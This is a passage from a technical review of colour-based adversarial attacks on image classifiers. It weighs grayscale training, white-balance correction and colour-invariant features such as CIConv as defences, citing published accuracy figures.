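| Caltech-101 (varied objects) | 32.68% ± 1.55 | 33.79% ± 3.09 | no figure |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.86% ± 1.14 | 8.45% ± 0.68 | 7.4 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 varied classes) | 32.00% ± 0.63 | 32.04% ± 0.66 | 29.2 points |
| Stanford Cars (car models) | 25.41% ± 0.96 | 24.71% ± 0.93 | no figure |
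| Oxford Pets (cat and dog breeds) | 31.52% ± 2.05 | 30.38% ± 0.35 | 20.9 points |
| STL-10 (ten broad classes) | 18.59% ± 1.65 | 18.71% ± 1.47 | 6.2 points |

Every difference in accuracy between colour and gray training is small compared with the variation between runs. Gray training gives slightly higher accuracy on cars and pets, though the evidence for a real gain is weak.

The comparison with the last column is not exact because the networks differ. On Oxford Pets, however, the two colour-trained networks have almost the same clean accuracy, 68.5% and 68.6%. The colour-trained ResNet-18 falls to 47.8% on gray pictures, while the gray-trained network reaches 69.6%. Networks trained in colour evidently rely on coat colour, but a network trained on gray pictures can be about as accurate without it.

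Colour may be more of a distraction on cars. Most models come in many paints, so a network can learn to rely on colours that just happen to be common in a small training set. Consistent with this explanation, randomly changing the colours during training also helped. The error fell to 22.38% on cars, a larger improvement than gray training gave, and to 30.06% on pets.

On CIFAR-10, the gray-trained networks of Laidlaw and Feizi lost 3.9 points of accuracy and those of Zhang, Liu and colleagues lost 1.9, compared with 0.6 for Yang and colleagues. It seems fair to expect a loss of one to four points for pictures this small, which have little detail to make up for the missing colour.

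Face recognition is the best-documented case in which colour hardly matters. In *What's color got to do with it?*, Bhatta, Mery and colleagues (2023) trained networks on 3.9 million face photographs from the web, after removing those that were already gray. They then trained the same networks on gray copies and tested both versions mainly on colour photographs.

ResNet-101, the deepest network, averaged 97.45% accuracy on five standard benchmarks after training on colour images and 97.48% after training on grayscale images. The much shallower ResNet-18 was slightly but significantly less accurate after grayscale training, at 96.13% against 96.38%. Bhatta and colleagues suggest that shallow networks rely more on simple cues such as colour because they are less able to learn complicated ones.

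To find the reason, they took ten photographs each of 200 people, averaged the skin colour in each photograph and checked whether the closest match belonged to the same person. This worked better than chance among a few people, but the advantage shrank towards zero as they added more, because the same person's skin colour varies too much between photographs.

In another test, a ResNet-50 had one filter in its first layer instead of 64. The network learned something close to a grayscale conversion, and its average accuracy was 97.25%, against 97.28% for the 64-filter version. For faces, a defender can probably discard colour with almost no loss of accuracy, provided the network is deep enough.

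### Classes that need colour

Shape and texture help a lot in telling apart faces, cars or dog breeds, but much less in telling a lemon from a lime. Psychologists call an object colour-diagnostic if its colour helps people to recognise it.

Singh and colleagues report that Tanaka and Presnell (1999) asked people to name objects shown in their usual colours, in gray and in wrong colours. People were fastest with the usual colours, slower with gray and slowest with the wrong colours. Colour helped with objects strongly associated with a particular colour, typically natural ones such as fruit, but made little difference for manufactured objects such as airplanes.

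Convolutional networks show a similar division. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues, 2017) examined the features that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, uses to identify strawberries. In one intermediate layer, the most relevant unit responded to red objects, the next two to dots and bumps, and the fourth to roughly triangular natural objects. Gray and unripe strawberries did not activate the red detector, and the network often misclassified them.

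They then gave the network gray copies of the whole ImageNet validation set and measured the change for each group of classes:

| Group | Change on gray pictures |
|---|---|
| Dishes (prepared food) | −67% |
| Fruits | −60% |
| Vegetables | −43% |
| Wheeled vehicles | −3% |
| Measuring instruments | −1% |
| Electronic equipment | 0% |
| Seats | 0% |

The network mostly mistook the food for things such as tableware, cookware, containers, fungi and fish. (The paper calls its measure precision, the share of pictures labelled as fruit that really show fruit. The errors it describes are missed fruit, which would lower recall instead, so the exact meaning of the percentages is a little uncertain.)

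The network relied on colour much more for food than for vehicles. Unfamiliarity with gray images cannot explain this difference by itself, because gray vehicles were as new to the network as gray fruit, and it still recognised them almost as well as coloured ones.

Singh and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on colour images, either from scratch or from ImageNet-pretrained weights, and tested it on grayscale images. Accuracy fell most for flowers and birds.

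| Dataset | From scratch, colour | From scratch, gray | ImageNet start, colour | ImageNet start, gray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Flowers (102 kinds) | 92.0% | 16.9% | 97.4% | 64.8% |
| CUB-200 (200 bird species) | 61.4% | 12.4% | 77.4% | 31.0% |
| Oxford Pets (37 breeds) | 68.6% | 47.8% | 88.5% | 72.1% |

Three other architectures trained from scratch gave similar patterns, and Singh and colleagues conclude that the dataset matters more than the architecture. They note that the datasets with smaller accuracy losses also tend to have fewer classes, so the number of classes may matter as well as their colours. The experiment does not separate these two effects.

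Wrong colours reduced accuracy more than removing colour did, as they did with people. Singh and colleagues swapped the channels so that red became blue, green became red and blue became green. The networks trained from scratch then classified only 9.7% of flowers and 6.0% of birds correctly. The swap was the same for every picture and was not optimised against the networks, so an attacker free to choose the colour shift could reduce accuracy at least as much.

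These results all come from networks trained on colour images, so they may overstate how much colour is worth. On pets, a network trained from scratch in colour lost 21 points when tested on gray images, but training on gray images instead did not reduce accuracy. Part of the loss on flowers and birds could also come from switching from colour to gray between training and testing.

Singh and colleagues also trained the ImageNet version on pictures with random colour changes and randomly swapped channels, then again on normal pictures. On gray pictures, it then classified 85.4% of flowers, 45.4% of birds and 77.7% of pets correctly. The unavoidable loss from removing colour is therefore at most about 12 points for flowers, 32 for birds and 11 for pets, compared with the ImageNet version on colour pictures.

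Training specifically on grayscale images would probably reduce these losses further. It may remove nearly all of the loss for pets, but that seems unlikely for birds, since many species differ mainly in the colour of a patch of feathers. Training the same network on grayscale images of birds would settle the question.

### What an average can hide

Suppose a classifier has 100 classes, with the same number of test pictures in each, and gets 90% right in every class. After conversion to gray, 95 classes stay at 90% and five kinds of fruit fall to 30%. The new average is

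(95 × 90% + 5 × 30%) / 100 = 87%

Without colour, average accuracy falls by only 3 points, but accuracy on the five fruits falls by 60 points. At a supermarket checkout where those fruits make up half of the pictures, overall accuracy would be 60%.

This could affect the reassuring results for gray training. Ten of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 are flowers, fruit or vegetables. If gray training lowered accuracy on each of them by 5 points and didn't change the others, average accuracy would fall by half a point. That is less than the standard deviation of about 0.6 points that Yang and colleagues report, so their comparison could easily fail to show it. Small gains on classes where colour is a distraction could also offset the whole loss in the average.

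A benchmark that rarely requires colour can hide the problem even more thoroughly. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) tests models that control a simulated robot arm from camera pictures and written instructions. On one set of tasks, the ordinary model succeeded 89.4% of the time with colour pictures and 10.0% with gray ones. A second model, trained with varied colours to make it more robust, succeeded 89.8% of the time with colour pictures and 90.5% with gray ones.

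The second model scores better on all of these measures, but the tasks seldom include objects that differ only in colour. The model had learned to ignore colour altogether, so it would have no good way to choose correctly if told to pick up the red cup from a row of otherwise identical cups.

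## Correcting the colour cast before classification

Unlike grayscale conversion, colour-cast correction tries to remove only the colour that comes from the light. White plates look orange in a photograph taken by candlelight, but the people at the table still see them as white. Psychologists call this ability colour constancy. Computer vision researchers use the same name for estimating the colour of the light in a picture and correcting for it. Photographers call this correction white balance, and most digital cameras do it automatically.

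Colour correction treats a recolouring as if unusual lighting had caused it. The more closely the attacker's change resembles the effect of such lighting, the more of it the correction removes.

### Estimating the light and dividing it out

The standard correction is the von Kries model, named after the physiologist Johannes von Kries. It gives each channel its own scaling factor. If the light has the colour (e_R, e_G, e_B), a pixel (R, G, B) becomes

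(t · R/e_R, t · G/e_G, t · B/e_B)

where t sets the overall brightness. In light of colour (1.2, 1, 0.8), white paper might photograph as (240, 200, 160), and the correction with t = 1 returns it to (200, 200, 200).

Estimating the light is harder, because a pink pixel could show white paper in pink light or pink paper in white light. The gray-world method assumes that the surfaces in a scene average out to gray, so the average pixel has the colour of the light:

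e_c = (1/N) · Σ x_c(i), for each channel c

Here x_c(i) is the value of channel c at pixel i, and N is the number of pixels. The white-patch method assumes that the highest value in each channel comes from a surface that reflects all of the light:

e_c = the largest x_c(i) in the picture

*Boosting Illuminant Estimation in Deep Color Constancy through Enhancing Brightness Robustness* (Xie, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula from 2007 that covers both gray-world and white-patch. It raises the values in a channel to a power p, averages them and takes the p-th root. With p = 1 this is gray-world, and as p grows it approaches white-patch.

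Researchers measure the error of an estimate as the angle between the estimated and true light, treated as vectors in RGB space. For nearly white light, an angle of 3 degrees is an error of about 12% in one channel. On ColorChecker, a standard set of photographs, Xie and colleagues list average errors of 7.55 degrees for white-patch, 3.67 degrees for a method with an intermediate p, and 1.58 degrees for C4, a neural network.

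Gray-world correction fails when one colour fills the frame. It changes the average colour of a lemon close-up from (220, 200, 60) to (160, 160, 160), and that of a lime close-up from (120, 180, 60) to (120, 120, 120). In close-ups of objects that colour helps identify, the correction can therefore remove much of the same information as grayscale conversion.

### What gray-world correction cancels

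If an attacker multiplies the red channel of a whole picture by 1.3, every red value and the red average e_R grow by 30%, so the ratio R/e_R stays the same at every pixel. The same holds for green and blue. If t is a fixed number, the corrected picture is identical, apart from rounding, whatever three factors the attacker chose, and the classifier must return the same label.

A common version sets t to the average of the three channel means, so an attack can still change the brightness. If the means are (120, 100, 80) and the attacker multiplies the channels by 1.2, 1 and 0.8, the corrected picture has the right colours but is 2.7% brighter than before the attack. White-patch correction also cancels uniform factors, for the same reason.

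The guarantee fails if values are clipped at the top of the scale. Suppose half of the pixels have a red value of 100 and half have 200, and the attacker multiplies red by 1.5. The higher value should become 300 but stops at 255. Scaling the channel back to its original mean of 150 then gives 111 and 189, which restores the average but not the contrast.

Scaling each channel also cannot undo changes that mix channels. The 2018 hue and saturation attack can turn a red ball blue by moving the red values into the blue channel, and three scaling factors cannot move them back. *Color Channel Perturbation Attacks for Fooling Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) goes further and builds each new channel as a randomly weighted mix of the old ones. ReColorAdv can move reds one way and greens another, so uniform scaling of each channel is only a tiny part of the changes it can make.

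Even a tint over the whole picture can remain after correction if it adds to the colour values as well as scaling them. Suppose a picture that is half dark gray, (100, 100, 100), and half light gray, (200, 200, 200), is blended equally with magenta, (255, 0, 255). After gray-world correction, the dark half is still pinkish, at about (140, 107, 140), and the light half has turned green, at about (180, 213, 180).

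The optimised attack in *Adversarial Color Film* produces hazy pictures much like this blend. A genetic algorithm chose the film's colour and strength for each picture, using only the classifier's confidence scores. The attack fooled a ResNet-50 on 95.9% of 1,000 ImageNet pictures it had classified correctly. Printed films in front of an iPhone 6s succeeded in 80.8% of 26 indoor tests and 86.7% of 105 outdoor ones. Phone cameras normally balance colours automatically, so these films probably got past some correction. Measuring how much the correction helped would require a comparison with it switched off.

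Finally, one set of factors cannot correct a cast that differs across the picture. Suppose a gray wall, (100, 100, 100), is lit by an orange lamp on the left and a blue one on the right, so that the halves photograph as (120, 100, 80) and (80, 100, 120). The average is still (100, 100, 100), so gray-world correction changes nothing.

### Learned correction for finished photographs

Coloured light multiplies the values that a camera's sensor records, which suits the von Kries model. However, most classifiers receive finished photographs, and cameras adjust tones, hue and saturation after balancing the colours, in ways that are not simple multiplications. *Perception-Inspired Color Space Design for Photo White Balance Editing* (2025) gives this as the reason linear corrections cannot be applied directly to finished photographs.

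Afifi and Brown (2019) tested gray-world correction in *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?* and also found it inadequate for finished photographs. They show pictures of dogs that AlexNet, an early convolutional network, misclassified both before and after the correction.

They used a learned method called WB-sRGB instead. It takes a large collection of photographs with wrong white balance, each paired with a correct version, and fits a polynomial function to each pair that turns the wrong colours into the right ones. For a new picture, it finds the examples with the most similar mix of colours, averages their functions with more weight on the closest matches, and applies the result to every pixel. Because the function can include products such as red times green, it can undo changes that scaling red, green and blue separately cannot.

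Neural networks now do much of this work. *Deep White-Balance Editing* (2020) uses one encoder to summarise the picture and three decoders to produce versions with correct, indoor and outdoor white balance. For scenes with several lamps, *WB LUTs* (2024) describes an earlier method that renders a picture at several fixed colour temperatures and uses a network to blend the versions differently in each region. This could in principle handle the wall with two lamps. However, *Image Color Correction, Enhancement, and Editing* (Afifi, 2021) lists scenes with more than one light as a direction for future research.

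### Wrong white balance and classifiers

To measure how colour casts affect classifiers, Afifi and Brown ran the WB-sRGB procedure in reverse. They took 1,797 correctly balanced photographs, each also rendered at five colour temperatures, from 2,850 to 7,500 kelvin, in each of two camera styles. For every rendering they fitted a matrix that computes the new red, green and blue values from the original three channels, their squares and their pairwise products. To add a cast to a new picture, they averaged the matrices of the 25 photographs with the most similar colours.

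Applying the same ten colour casts to every ImageNet validation picture lowered the accuracy of six standard networks by between 10.2 and 11.2 points. These drops are averages over the ten casts, so they understate what an attacker could do by choosing the most damaging cast for each picture.

On CIFAR-100, simulated colour casts reduced an AlexNet's accuracy from 76.8% to 52.6%. Adding simulated casts to its training data raised accuracy on pictures with casts to 67.0%, but lowered accuracy on the original pictures to 73.5%. Afifi and Brown acknowledge that the comparison favours this kind of training, because the same simulator produced the training and test casts.

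They therefore built an external test set from 518 unprocessed camera files showing objects from the CIFAR-10 classes. They rendered these with various white-balance settings in Adobe Camera Raw, a program that imitates a camera's own processing, to produce 15,098 test pictures. The table compares two networks, AlexNet and the much smaller SmallNet, after different kinds of training. "Corrected" means that WB-sRGB processed the badly balanced pictures before classification.

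| Network and training pictures | Good white balance | Wrong white balance | Wrong, then corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmallNet, original | 46.7% | 40.4% | 46.1% |
| SmallNet, corrected by WB-sRGB | 49.6% | 47.1% | 49.2% |
| SmallNet, with random RGB shifts | 47.4% | 47.5% | 47.0% |
| SmallNet, with simulated casts | 49.4% | 49.6% | 48.4% |
| AlexNet, original | 79.2% | 73.4% | 77.2% |
| AlexNet, corrected by WB-sRGB | 78.4% | 75.7% | 78.4% |
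| AlexNet, with random RGB shifts | 79.1% | 77.9% | 78.3% |
| AlexNet, with simulated casts | 79.9% | 78.8% | 78.7% |

Wrong white balance lowered the accuracy of the two original networks by 6.3 and 5.8 points. Correction at test time recovered most of this, 5.7 points for SmallNet and 3.8 for AlexNet, without retraining. Training on simulated casts worked better, and adding correction to it slightly reduced accuracy. Training on crude random shifts, which look nothing like real casts, also beat correction alone. These results give a defender who can retrain the classifier little reason to use correction as the main defence against ordinary casts. Correction makes more sense for a model that is too expensive to retrain.

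The more recent evidence comes from related tasks. Zhang, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the color accuracy of lighting estimation models*, studied networks that infer a room's lighting from one photograph, so that software can insert virtual objects convincingly. Their test set has 2,233 pictures of 78 indoor scenes, taken with a camera's own white-balance settings. Applying a white-balance network at test time gave the best colour accuracy, while training with varied light colours made accuracy worse.

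This is the opposite of Afifi and Brown's ranking, plausibly because the tasks differ. A lighting model has to output the colour of the light, so Zhang, Davis and colleagues recorded the correction and reversed it on the output. A classifier only has to ignore that colour, which it can learn to do from varied training pictures.

*Lights, Camera, Malfunction* comes closer to an attack by testing spotlights on real robots, with automatic white balance and exposure switched on throughout. The researchers optimised the spotlight's colour, strength, height and width in simulation, limited the candidates to red, green and blue, and kept the one that worked best in the real workspace. It cut the success rate of SmolVLA, a robot-control model, from 67.5% to zero at putting a red ball in a bin, and from 78.8% to 21.3% when the model had to choose between a red and a blue ball.

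The study did not repeat these trials without white balance, so it does not measure how much the correction helped, but the correction clearly did not help enough. A spotlight also changes brightness and casts shadows, which a single set of colour factors would not remove. Training on pictures with varied brightness and saturation but unchanged hue worked far better. The model then chose the correct ball in 88.8% of trials under the spotlight attack and 95.0% without it.

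### Attacking the estimate of the light

An attacker can also use the correction itself to recolour a whole image with a local edit. Suppose the attacker changes a tenth of the pixels in a uniform gray picture from (100, 100, 100) to (250, 100, 100). The red average rises to 115 while the others stay at 100. With t at the average of the three means, 105, gray-world correction multiplies red by 0.913 and the other channels by 1.05. The pixels that the attacker left alone become about (91, 105, 105), though they would have reached the classifier unchanged without the correction.

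The estimate in this example is off by nearly 4 degrees, about half of white-patch's average error on ColorChecker. A classifier that tolerates ordinary estimation errors might therefore tolerate this attack too. However, an attacker can choose the direction of the error and make it larger.

The correction can even change a colour by more than the attacker's limit allows. Suppose a small object of colour (200, 100, 100) stands in front of a dark gray wall of colour (50, 50, 50) that fills nearly all of the picture. The attacker adds 25 to the wall's red channel, which is within the limit of the RGB version of ReColorAdv, and leaves the object unchanged. The average colour is now close to (75, 50, 50). Gray-world correction turns the wall gray again and changes the object to about (156, 117, 117). The object's red value has dropped by 44, although the attacker changed no pixel by more than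 25.

White-patch correction is easier to manipulate. If the highest value in every channel is 200, the correction multiplies all three channels by 255/200, or 1.275, and a gray pixel stays gray. Changing one pixel to (255, 200, 200) reduces the red factor to 1 and leaves the other two at 1.275. The rest of the picture then loses about a fifth of its red relative to green and blue. A defender could ignore the brightest 1% of values, but the attacker could then change slightly more than 1% of the pixels.

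Neural estimators make smaller errors on ordinary photographs, but they have other weaknesses. Xie and colleagues rendered 20 scenes under lights of fixed colours while varying the brightness and moving one of the lamps, then trained six neural estimators on half of the lamp positions. Average errors were between 0.12 and 0.79 degrees on those positions and between 0.81 and 2.96 degrees on the others. Part of the increase is surely ordinary overfitting, because the lower errors were measured on the training pictures. But the true colour of the light was the same in both halves, so the estimates depended on something they should have ignored.

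They then used gradient steps to find brightness changes that increase the estimators' error in estimating the light. A curve with 32 adjustable numbers brightens or darkens each pixel according to its original brightness, multiplying its three channels by the same factor. If a defender used such an estimator, an attacker could change only brightness and let the correction add a colour cast.

Xie and colleagues instead trained the estimators on these altered pictures to make them more accurate, which reduced errors by about 5% on average. They did not connect the estimators to a classifier, so their study shows how to build the attack but not how much damage it would do to a defended classifier. Errors in the estimate do carry over to the corrected picture. *Illuminant-Adaptive 3D Lookup Tables for Camera Color Correction* (2026) simulated the typical mistakes of a neural estimator and found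 that colour errors after correction rose.

### Optimising through the correction

A white-box attacker does not need to work out such tricks by hand. With gray-world correction and a fixed t, the corrected value of a channel at pixel i is y_i = t · x_i/μ, where μ is the channel's mean. Its derivatives are

∂y_i/∂x_i = t/μ − t · x_i/(N · μ²)

∂y_i/∂x_j = −t · x_i/(N · μ²), for any other pixel j

The second line describes the effect of one pixel on another through the mean. This effect is tiny for a single pixel because N is large, but it adds up when the attacker changes a whole background. Standard software computes these derivatives automatically and combines them with the classifier's gradients. The attack then finds the most effective mix of direct changes and changes to the estimate. The attacker can get gradients through a neural correction step in the same way.

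Some correction methods include steps without useful gradients, such as WB-sRGB's search for similar pictures, but these steps are a weak obstacle to an attacker. The attacker can run the real correction in the forward pass and use the gradient of a simpler function in the backward pass, a method known as BPDA. *Content-Adaptive Pixel Discretization to Improve Model Robustness* (2020) describes how BPDA broke several earlier preprocessing defences, even when the simpler function just returned the picture unchanged.

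Keeping the camera hardware's workings secret does not prevent the attack either. In *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021) attacked a classifier behind two commercial image-processing chips whose workings they could not inspect. They trained a neural network to imitate each chip, then used its gradients to optimise small changes to the raw sensor data. The attacks made the classifier output a randomly chosen wrong label for 93.5% of pictures with one chip and 94.4% with the other. The changes were Lp-bounded perturbations rather than recolourings, but the same method should work for colour changes.

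The most encouraging result against an adaptive attack for this kind of preprocessing also concerns Lp-bounded changes. *All You Need is RAW* (Zhang, Dong and Heide, 2021) converts each picture to an estimate of the raw sensor data and then back into a finished picture, with white balancing as one of the steps. Against projected gradient descent computed on the classifier alone, with changes of up to 4/255, a ResNet-101 with this defence kept 66.2% accuracy on ImageNet. Under BPDA it kept 38.9%, while six other preprocessing defences kept between 0.03% and 6.4%. The benefit probably has little to do with white balance, since reconstructing the sensor data can remove fine noise that changing the colour balance would not.

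There seems to be no published test of how much colour-cast correction protects a classifier against ReColorAdv or any other optimised recolouring attack. But ReColorAdv succeeds against ordinary grayscale networks, whose only input is brightness, and gray-world correction leaves most brightness changes in place because it can only rescale each channel as a whole. A classifier without adversarial training would therefore probably do about as badly with gray-world correction as without it.

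## Colour-invariant features

Colour-cast correction has to estimate the light, and an attacker can distort the estimate. Colour-invariant features don't need this estimate because they combine nearby pixel values so that certain changes in the light cancel out.

### Ratios of neighbouring pixels

Suppose two neighbouring pixels have red values of 80 and 40. If the red part of the light becomes 1.5 times as strong, the values become 120 and 60, but their ratio is still 2. The same holds for green and blue, each with its own factor, so ratios cancel the changes that von Kries scaling would reverse.

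Ratios between neighbouring pixels only require the light to be the same at those two pixels, not across the whole picture. Gray-world correction does nothing for a gray wall with an orange lamp on the left and a blue lamp on the right. The ratios within each half are still 1, as they would be in white light, and only those across the boundary are wrong.

*Color Constant Color Indexing* (Funt and Finlayson, 1995) used such ratios to recognise objects. An earlier method measured how much of a picture each colour covered and looked for a known object with a similar mix. Funt and Finlayson measured the mix of ratios instead. Their laboratory, the SFU Computational Vision Lab, reports in *Object Recognition Using Colour Indexing* that the two methods were about equally accurate under constant light, but the older one failed completely when the light changed. It also notes that the light cancels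 exactly only if each camera channel responds to a single wavelength. Real channels respond to broad bands, so a little of the light's effect remains.

Programs usually compute ratios as differences of logarithms, since log 80 − log 40 = log 2. Each difference is a simple filter on the logarithm of the picture, with weights that add up to zero. A neural network can learn such filters, and *You Only Look Around* (2024) uses them to detect objects in dark photographs.

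It also compares ratios between channels. Suppose a shadow halves the red value of a surface from 80 to 40 and its blue value from 60 to 30. The ratio across the shadow's edge is 2 in both channels, and dividing one ratio by the other gives 1, so the edge disappears. The edge between a light gray cup and a dark gray table also gives 1, so the cup's outline disappears too.

Channel ratios cancel colour changes that multiply pixel values, but not those that add to them. Highlights on shiny surfaces add light, which leaves a remainder in the ratios. *FRBNet* (2025) gives this remainder as its reason for separating light from surface by spatial frequency instead. Haze from the optimised coloured films also adds light, so neither ratios nor gray-world correction would fully cancel the films' effect.

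### Geusebroek's invariants

Geusebroek, van den Boomgaard and colleagues (2001), in *Color Invariance*, derived a family of invariants from a physical model of how surfaces reflect light. They first convert red, green and blue into three other numbers:

E = 0.06R + 0.63G + 0.27B

E_λ = 0.30R + 0.04G − 0.35B

E_λλ = 0.34R − 0.60G + 0.17B

E is the intensity of the light reaching the camera. E_λ mainly separates red and yellow from blue, and E_λλ separates green from red and blue. The invariants are edge detectors, which measure how quickly these numbers change across the picture. The one called W is

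W = √(W_x² + W_λx² + W_λλx² + W_y² + W_λy² + W_λλy²)

where

W_x = E_x/E, W_λx = E_λx/E, W_λλx = E_λλx/E

Here E_x is the rate at which E changes from left to right, and the terms with y are the corresponding rates from top to bottom. If every pixel value doubles, E and the rates of change all double, so W stays the same.

The other invariants cancel more of the effects of imaging conditions, but also discard more colour information. To measure this loss, Geusebroek and colleagues photographed 1,000 printed colour samples and counted how many each detector could distinguish.

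| Detector | Changes that cancel | Information lost besides flat areas | Colours told apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| E (no invariance) | None | None | 1,000 |
| W | Overall strength of the light | Overall brightness | 1,000 |
| C | Strength of the light, shading and shadows | Edges in brightness alone | 970 |
| N | Strength and colour of the light, shading and shadows | Edges in brightness alone, overall colour cast | 970 |
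| H | Strength of the light, shading, shadows and highlights | Edges in brightness or saturation alone | 460 |

The physical model holds only under certain conditions. For example, C and N assume matte surfaces, and C and H assume white light. H is also unstable for grayish colours, where hue is poorly defined, and this instability partly explains its low score.

W cancels only a factor shared by all three channels, although researchers call it a colour invariant. A tint that strengthens only red changes W, and so does a hue shift. For the red ball on a blue mat in the grayscale example, W is about 4.3 at the edge, calculated by dividing the difference between the two colours by their average intensity. A hue shift that turns the ball blue and the mat green lowers W to about 2.1.

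A network that uses W may still cope with hue shifts better than a grayscale one. In grayscale, the same shift makes the ball darker than the mat instead of lighter. W has no sign, so it still gives the network an edge in the same place, though a weaker one.

H comes closest to cancelling the 2018 hue attack, because the attack adds the same angle to every hue, which leaves the differences between neighbouring hues unchanged. The cancellation would only be rough, since H measures hue on a different scale from HSV.

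### CIConv, an invariant as the first layer

Lengyel, Garg and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Day-Night Domain Adaptation with a Physics Prior*, put these detectors into neural networks. Their Colour Invariant Convolution, or CIConv, replaces the colour picture with a single edge map, which an ordinary network then classifies. With W as the invariant, the layer computes

CIConv(x, y) = (log(W²(x, y) + ε) − m) / d

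The small constant ε keeps the logarithm finite where there is no edge. The numbers m and d are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithms over the whole picture, so all edge maps have similar ranges of values.

The layer has one learned parameter, s, which sets the width of the edge detector's blur to 2^s pixels. A wider blur suppresses more noise but also more fine detail. Lengyel and colleagues tried a range of fixed widths and found that a bad choice clearly lowered accuracy. The width the network learned from daytime pictures was also the best at night.

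The researchers wanted a network that learns only from daytime photographs but also works at night. For the main test, they collected photographs of ten common kinds of object and trained ResNet-18 networks on 10,000 daytime pictures. The ordinary network classified 80.4% of daytime and 48.3% of night-time test pictures correctly. With a first layer that computes the colour invariant W, the figures were 81.5% and 59.7%. A network that received only luminance, which is close to the grayscale defence, reached 80.7% and 51.4%.

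C, N and H cancel more changes than W but did worse at night, scoring 53.4%, 52.0% and 50.5%. They miss edges between grayish colours and amplify noise in dark areas, which matters a lot at night. W also did best on computer-generated pictures in which Lengyel and colleagues varied the lamp's strength and colour, even though only N is designed to cancel its colour.

Taking logarithms and normalising the colour picture without the edge detector made the ordinary network worse, so normalisation alone did not produce these gains. Without random colour changes during training, night-time accuracy fell to 53.6% for the network with W and 36.0% for the ordinary network.

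The layer also improved the labelling of each part of night-time street scenes, raising the average overlap with the correct regions from 34.1% to 41.6% on one dataset and from 30.6% to 34.5% on another. The best methods that also trained on night-time pictures reached 49.4% and 42.5%.

Later work uses CIConv as a baseline and outperforms it. In *Similarity Min-Max*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2023) train one network to darken daytime pictures in the way that most changes a classifier's features, then train the classifier to produce matching features for the dark and original versions. On the same night-time test, their method reached 65.9%, compared with 60.3% for CIConv and 53.3% for an ordinary ResNet-18. They argue that hand-designed operators do not adapt to complicated real scenes.

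Bad weather is harder for CIConv than darkness. *Rethinking Image Histogram Matching for Image Classification* (2025) trained CIConv on the same daytime pictures and measured 61.0% accuracy at night, but only 19.5% in fog, 25.6% in rain, 31.5% in sand and 24.0% in snow. Fog adds pale light to a scene, which division by E does not remove. The weather pictures also come from a different dataset, which probably explains part of the drop.

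None of these tests involves an attacker. They show how CIConv handles changes in light and weather that nobody chose to fool it.

### Accuracy under fixed hue shifts

The best evidence on recolouring comes from *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues, 2023), which compared CIConv using W against ordinary ResNets on eight datasets. Each "shifted" figure is an average over fixed hue shifts around the whole colour circle, not the result of an optimised attack.

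| Dataset | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, shifted | CIConv-W, clean | CIConv-W, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers-102 | 66.8% | 13.4% | 68.7% | 59.0% |
| Stanford Cars | 76.5% | 55.6% | 79.5% | 78.7% |
| Caltech-101 | 71.6% | 51.1% | 72.9% | 71.9% |
| Oxford Pets | 69.9% | 37.6% | 61.5% | 60.5% |
| STL-10 | 83.8% | 67.6% | 80.7% | 79.9% |
| ImageNet | 69.7% | 54.7% | 65.8% | 64.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 85.3% | 75.3% | 74.9% |
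| CIFAR-100 | 71.3% | 47.0% | 38.8% | 37.1% |

The gain is largest on flowers, where hue shifts lower the ordinary network's accuracy by 53 points and CIConv-W's by about 10. On the other seven datasets, CIConv-W loses less than 2 points. Flowers have vivid colours, so a hue shift probably changes edge strength more in flower images than in most photographs.

The change in accuracy on clean pictures varies far more, from a gain of 3 points on cars to a loss of 32 on CIFAR-100. Missing colour can't explain that loss, because networks trained on gray CIFAR-100 pictures were about as accurate as those trained on colour ones. CIConv also removes the brightness of flat areas and the direction of every edge, and its blur covers a larger part of a 32-by-32-pixel picture than of a bigger one.

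Results on STL-10 support this explanation. Its classes are much like those of CIFAR-10 but its pictures are larger, and CIConv-W loses only 3 points on it, against 18 on CIFAR-10. The larger loss matters for comparisons with ReColorAdv, whose main tests used CIFAR-10.

Random colour changes during training remain a strong alternative. When both networks were trained this way, the ordinary network classified 68.4% of the hue-shifted flowers correctly and CIConv-W classified 75.7%. CIConv-W was also slightly ahead on shifted cars and Caltech-101, but behind on the other five datasets, including ImageNet (65.0% against 67.1%). A defender who can retrain the network therefore gains little from the layer against hue shifts, except on a few datasets.

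Lengyel, Garg and colleagues tried the more obvious remedy of giving the network the edge map and the colour picture simply joined together, and accuracy fell. Including the colour picture would also let the attacker's colours back into the network.

### Small changes in dark areas

Dividing by a small number magnifies small changes. If two neighbouring pixels have values of 4 and 2, their ratio is 2. Raising the darker pixel by one level, which nobody would notice, lowers the ratio to 1.33. For values of 200 and 100, the same change lowers it only to 1.98.

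ReColorAdv can change the ratios between channel values without incurring a smoothness penalty. Suppose its colour function adds 25 to every channel of every colour, which the RGB version allows. The ratio between values of 40 and 20 falls from 2 to 1.44, while the ratio between 200 and 100 falls only to 1.8. The penalty is zero because every colour moves by the same amount.

Van de Weijer, Gevers and Geusebroek (2005), in *Edge and Corner Detection by Photometric Quasi-Invariants*, describe this instability for invariants that cancel shadows and shading. As the intensity approaches zero, the invariant has no limit, and noise swamps the signal in dark areas. They remedy this by multiplying the invariant by the intensity. The resulting quasi-invariant still gives no response at a shadow edge and is stable in the dark, but the strength of its response at other edges depends on the light. They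 therefore rule it out for invariant object recognition, which requires comparing different pictures, so it is of little use to a classifier.

CIConv's logarithm creates a similar weakness in bright, smooth areas. If ε is small enough, doubling a faint edge changes the output as much as doubling a strong one. In a pale sky where neighbouring regions have gray values of 200 and 202, an attacker can double the edge by changing 202 to 204. The layer's blur averages out separate changes to single pixels, but it protects less when an attacker shifts a whole region together, as ReColorAdv does.

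### Changing the edges themselves

W also responds to edges in brightness, so an attacker can still change the edge map by lightening some colours and darkening others. However, W is less affected than grayscale in the earlier example, where ReColorAdv created a grayscale edge between a red region and a green one. W already had an edge there because the regions differ in colour, and the attack only reduces that edge's strength from about 1.47 to 1.33.

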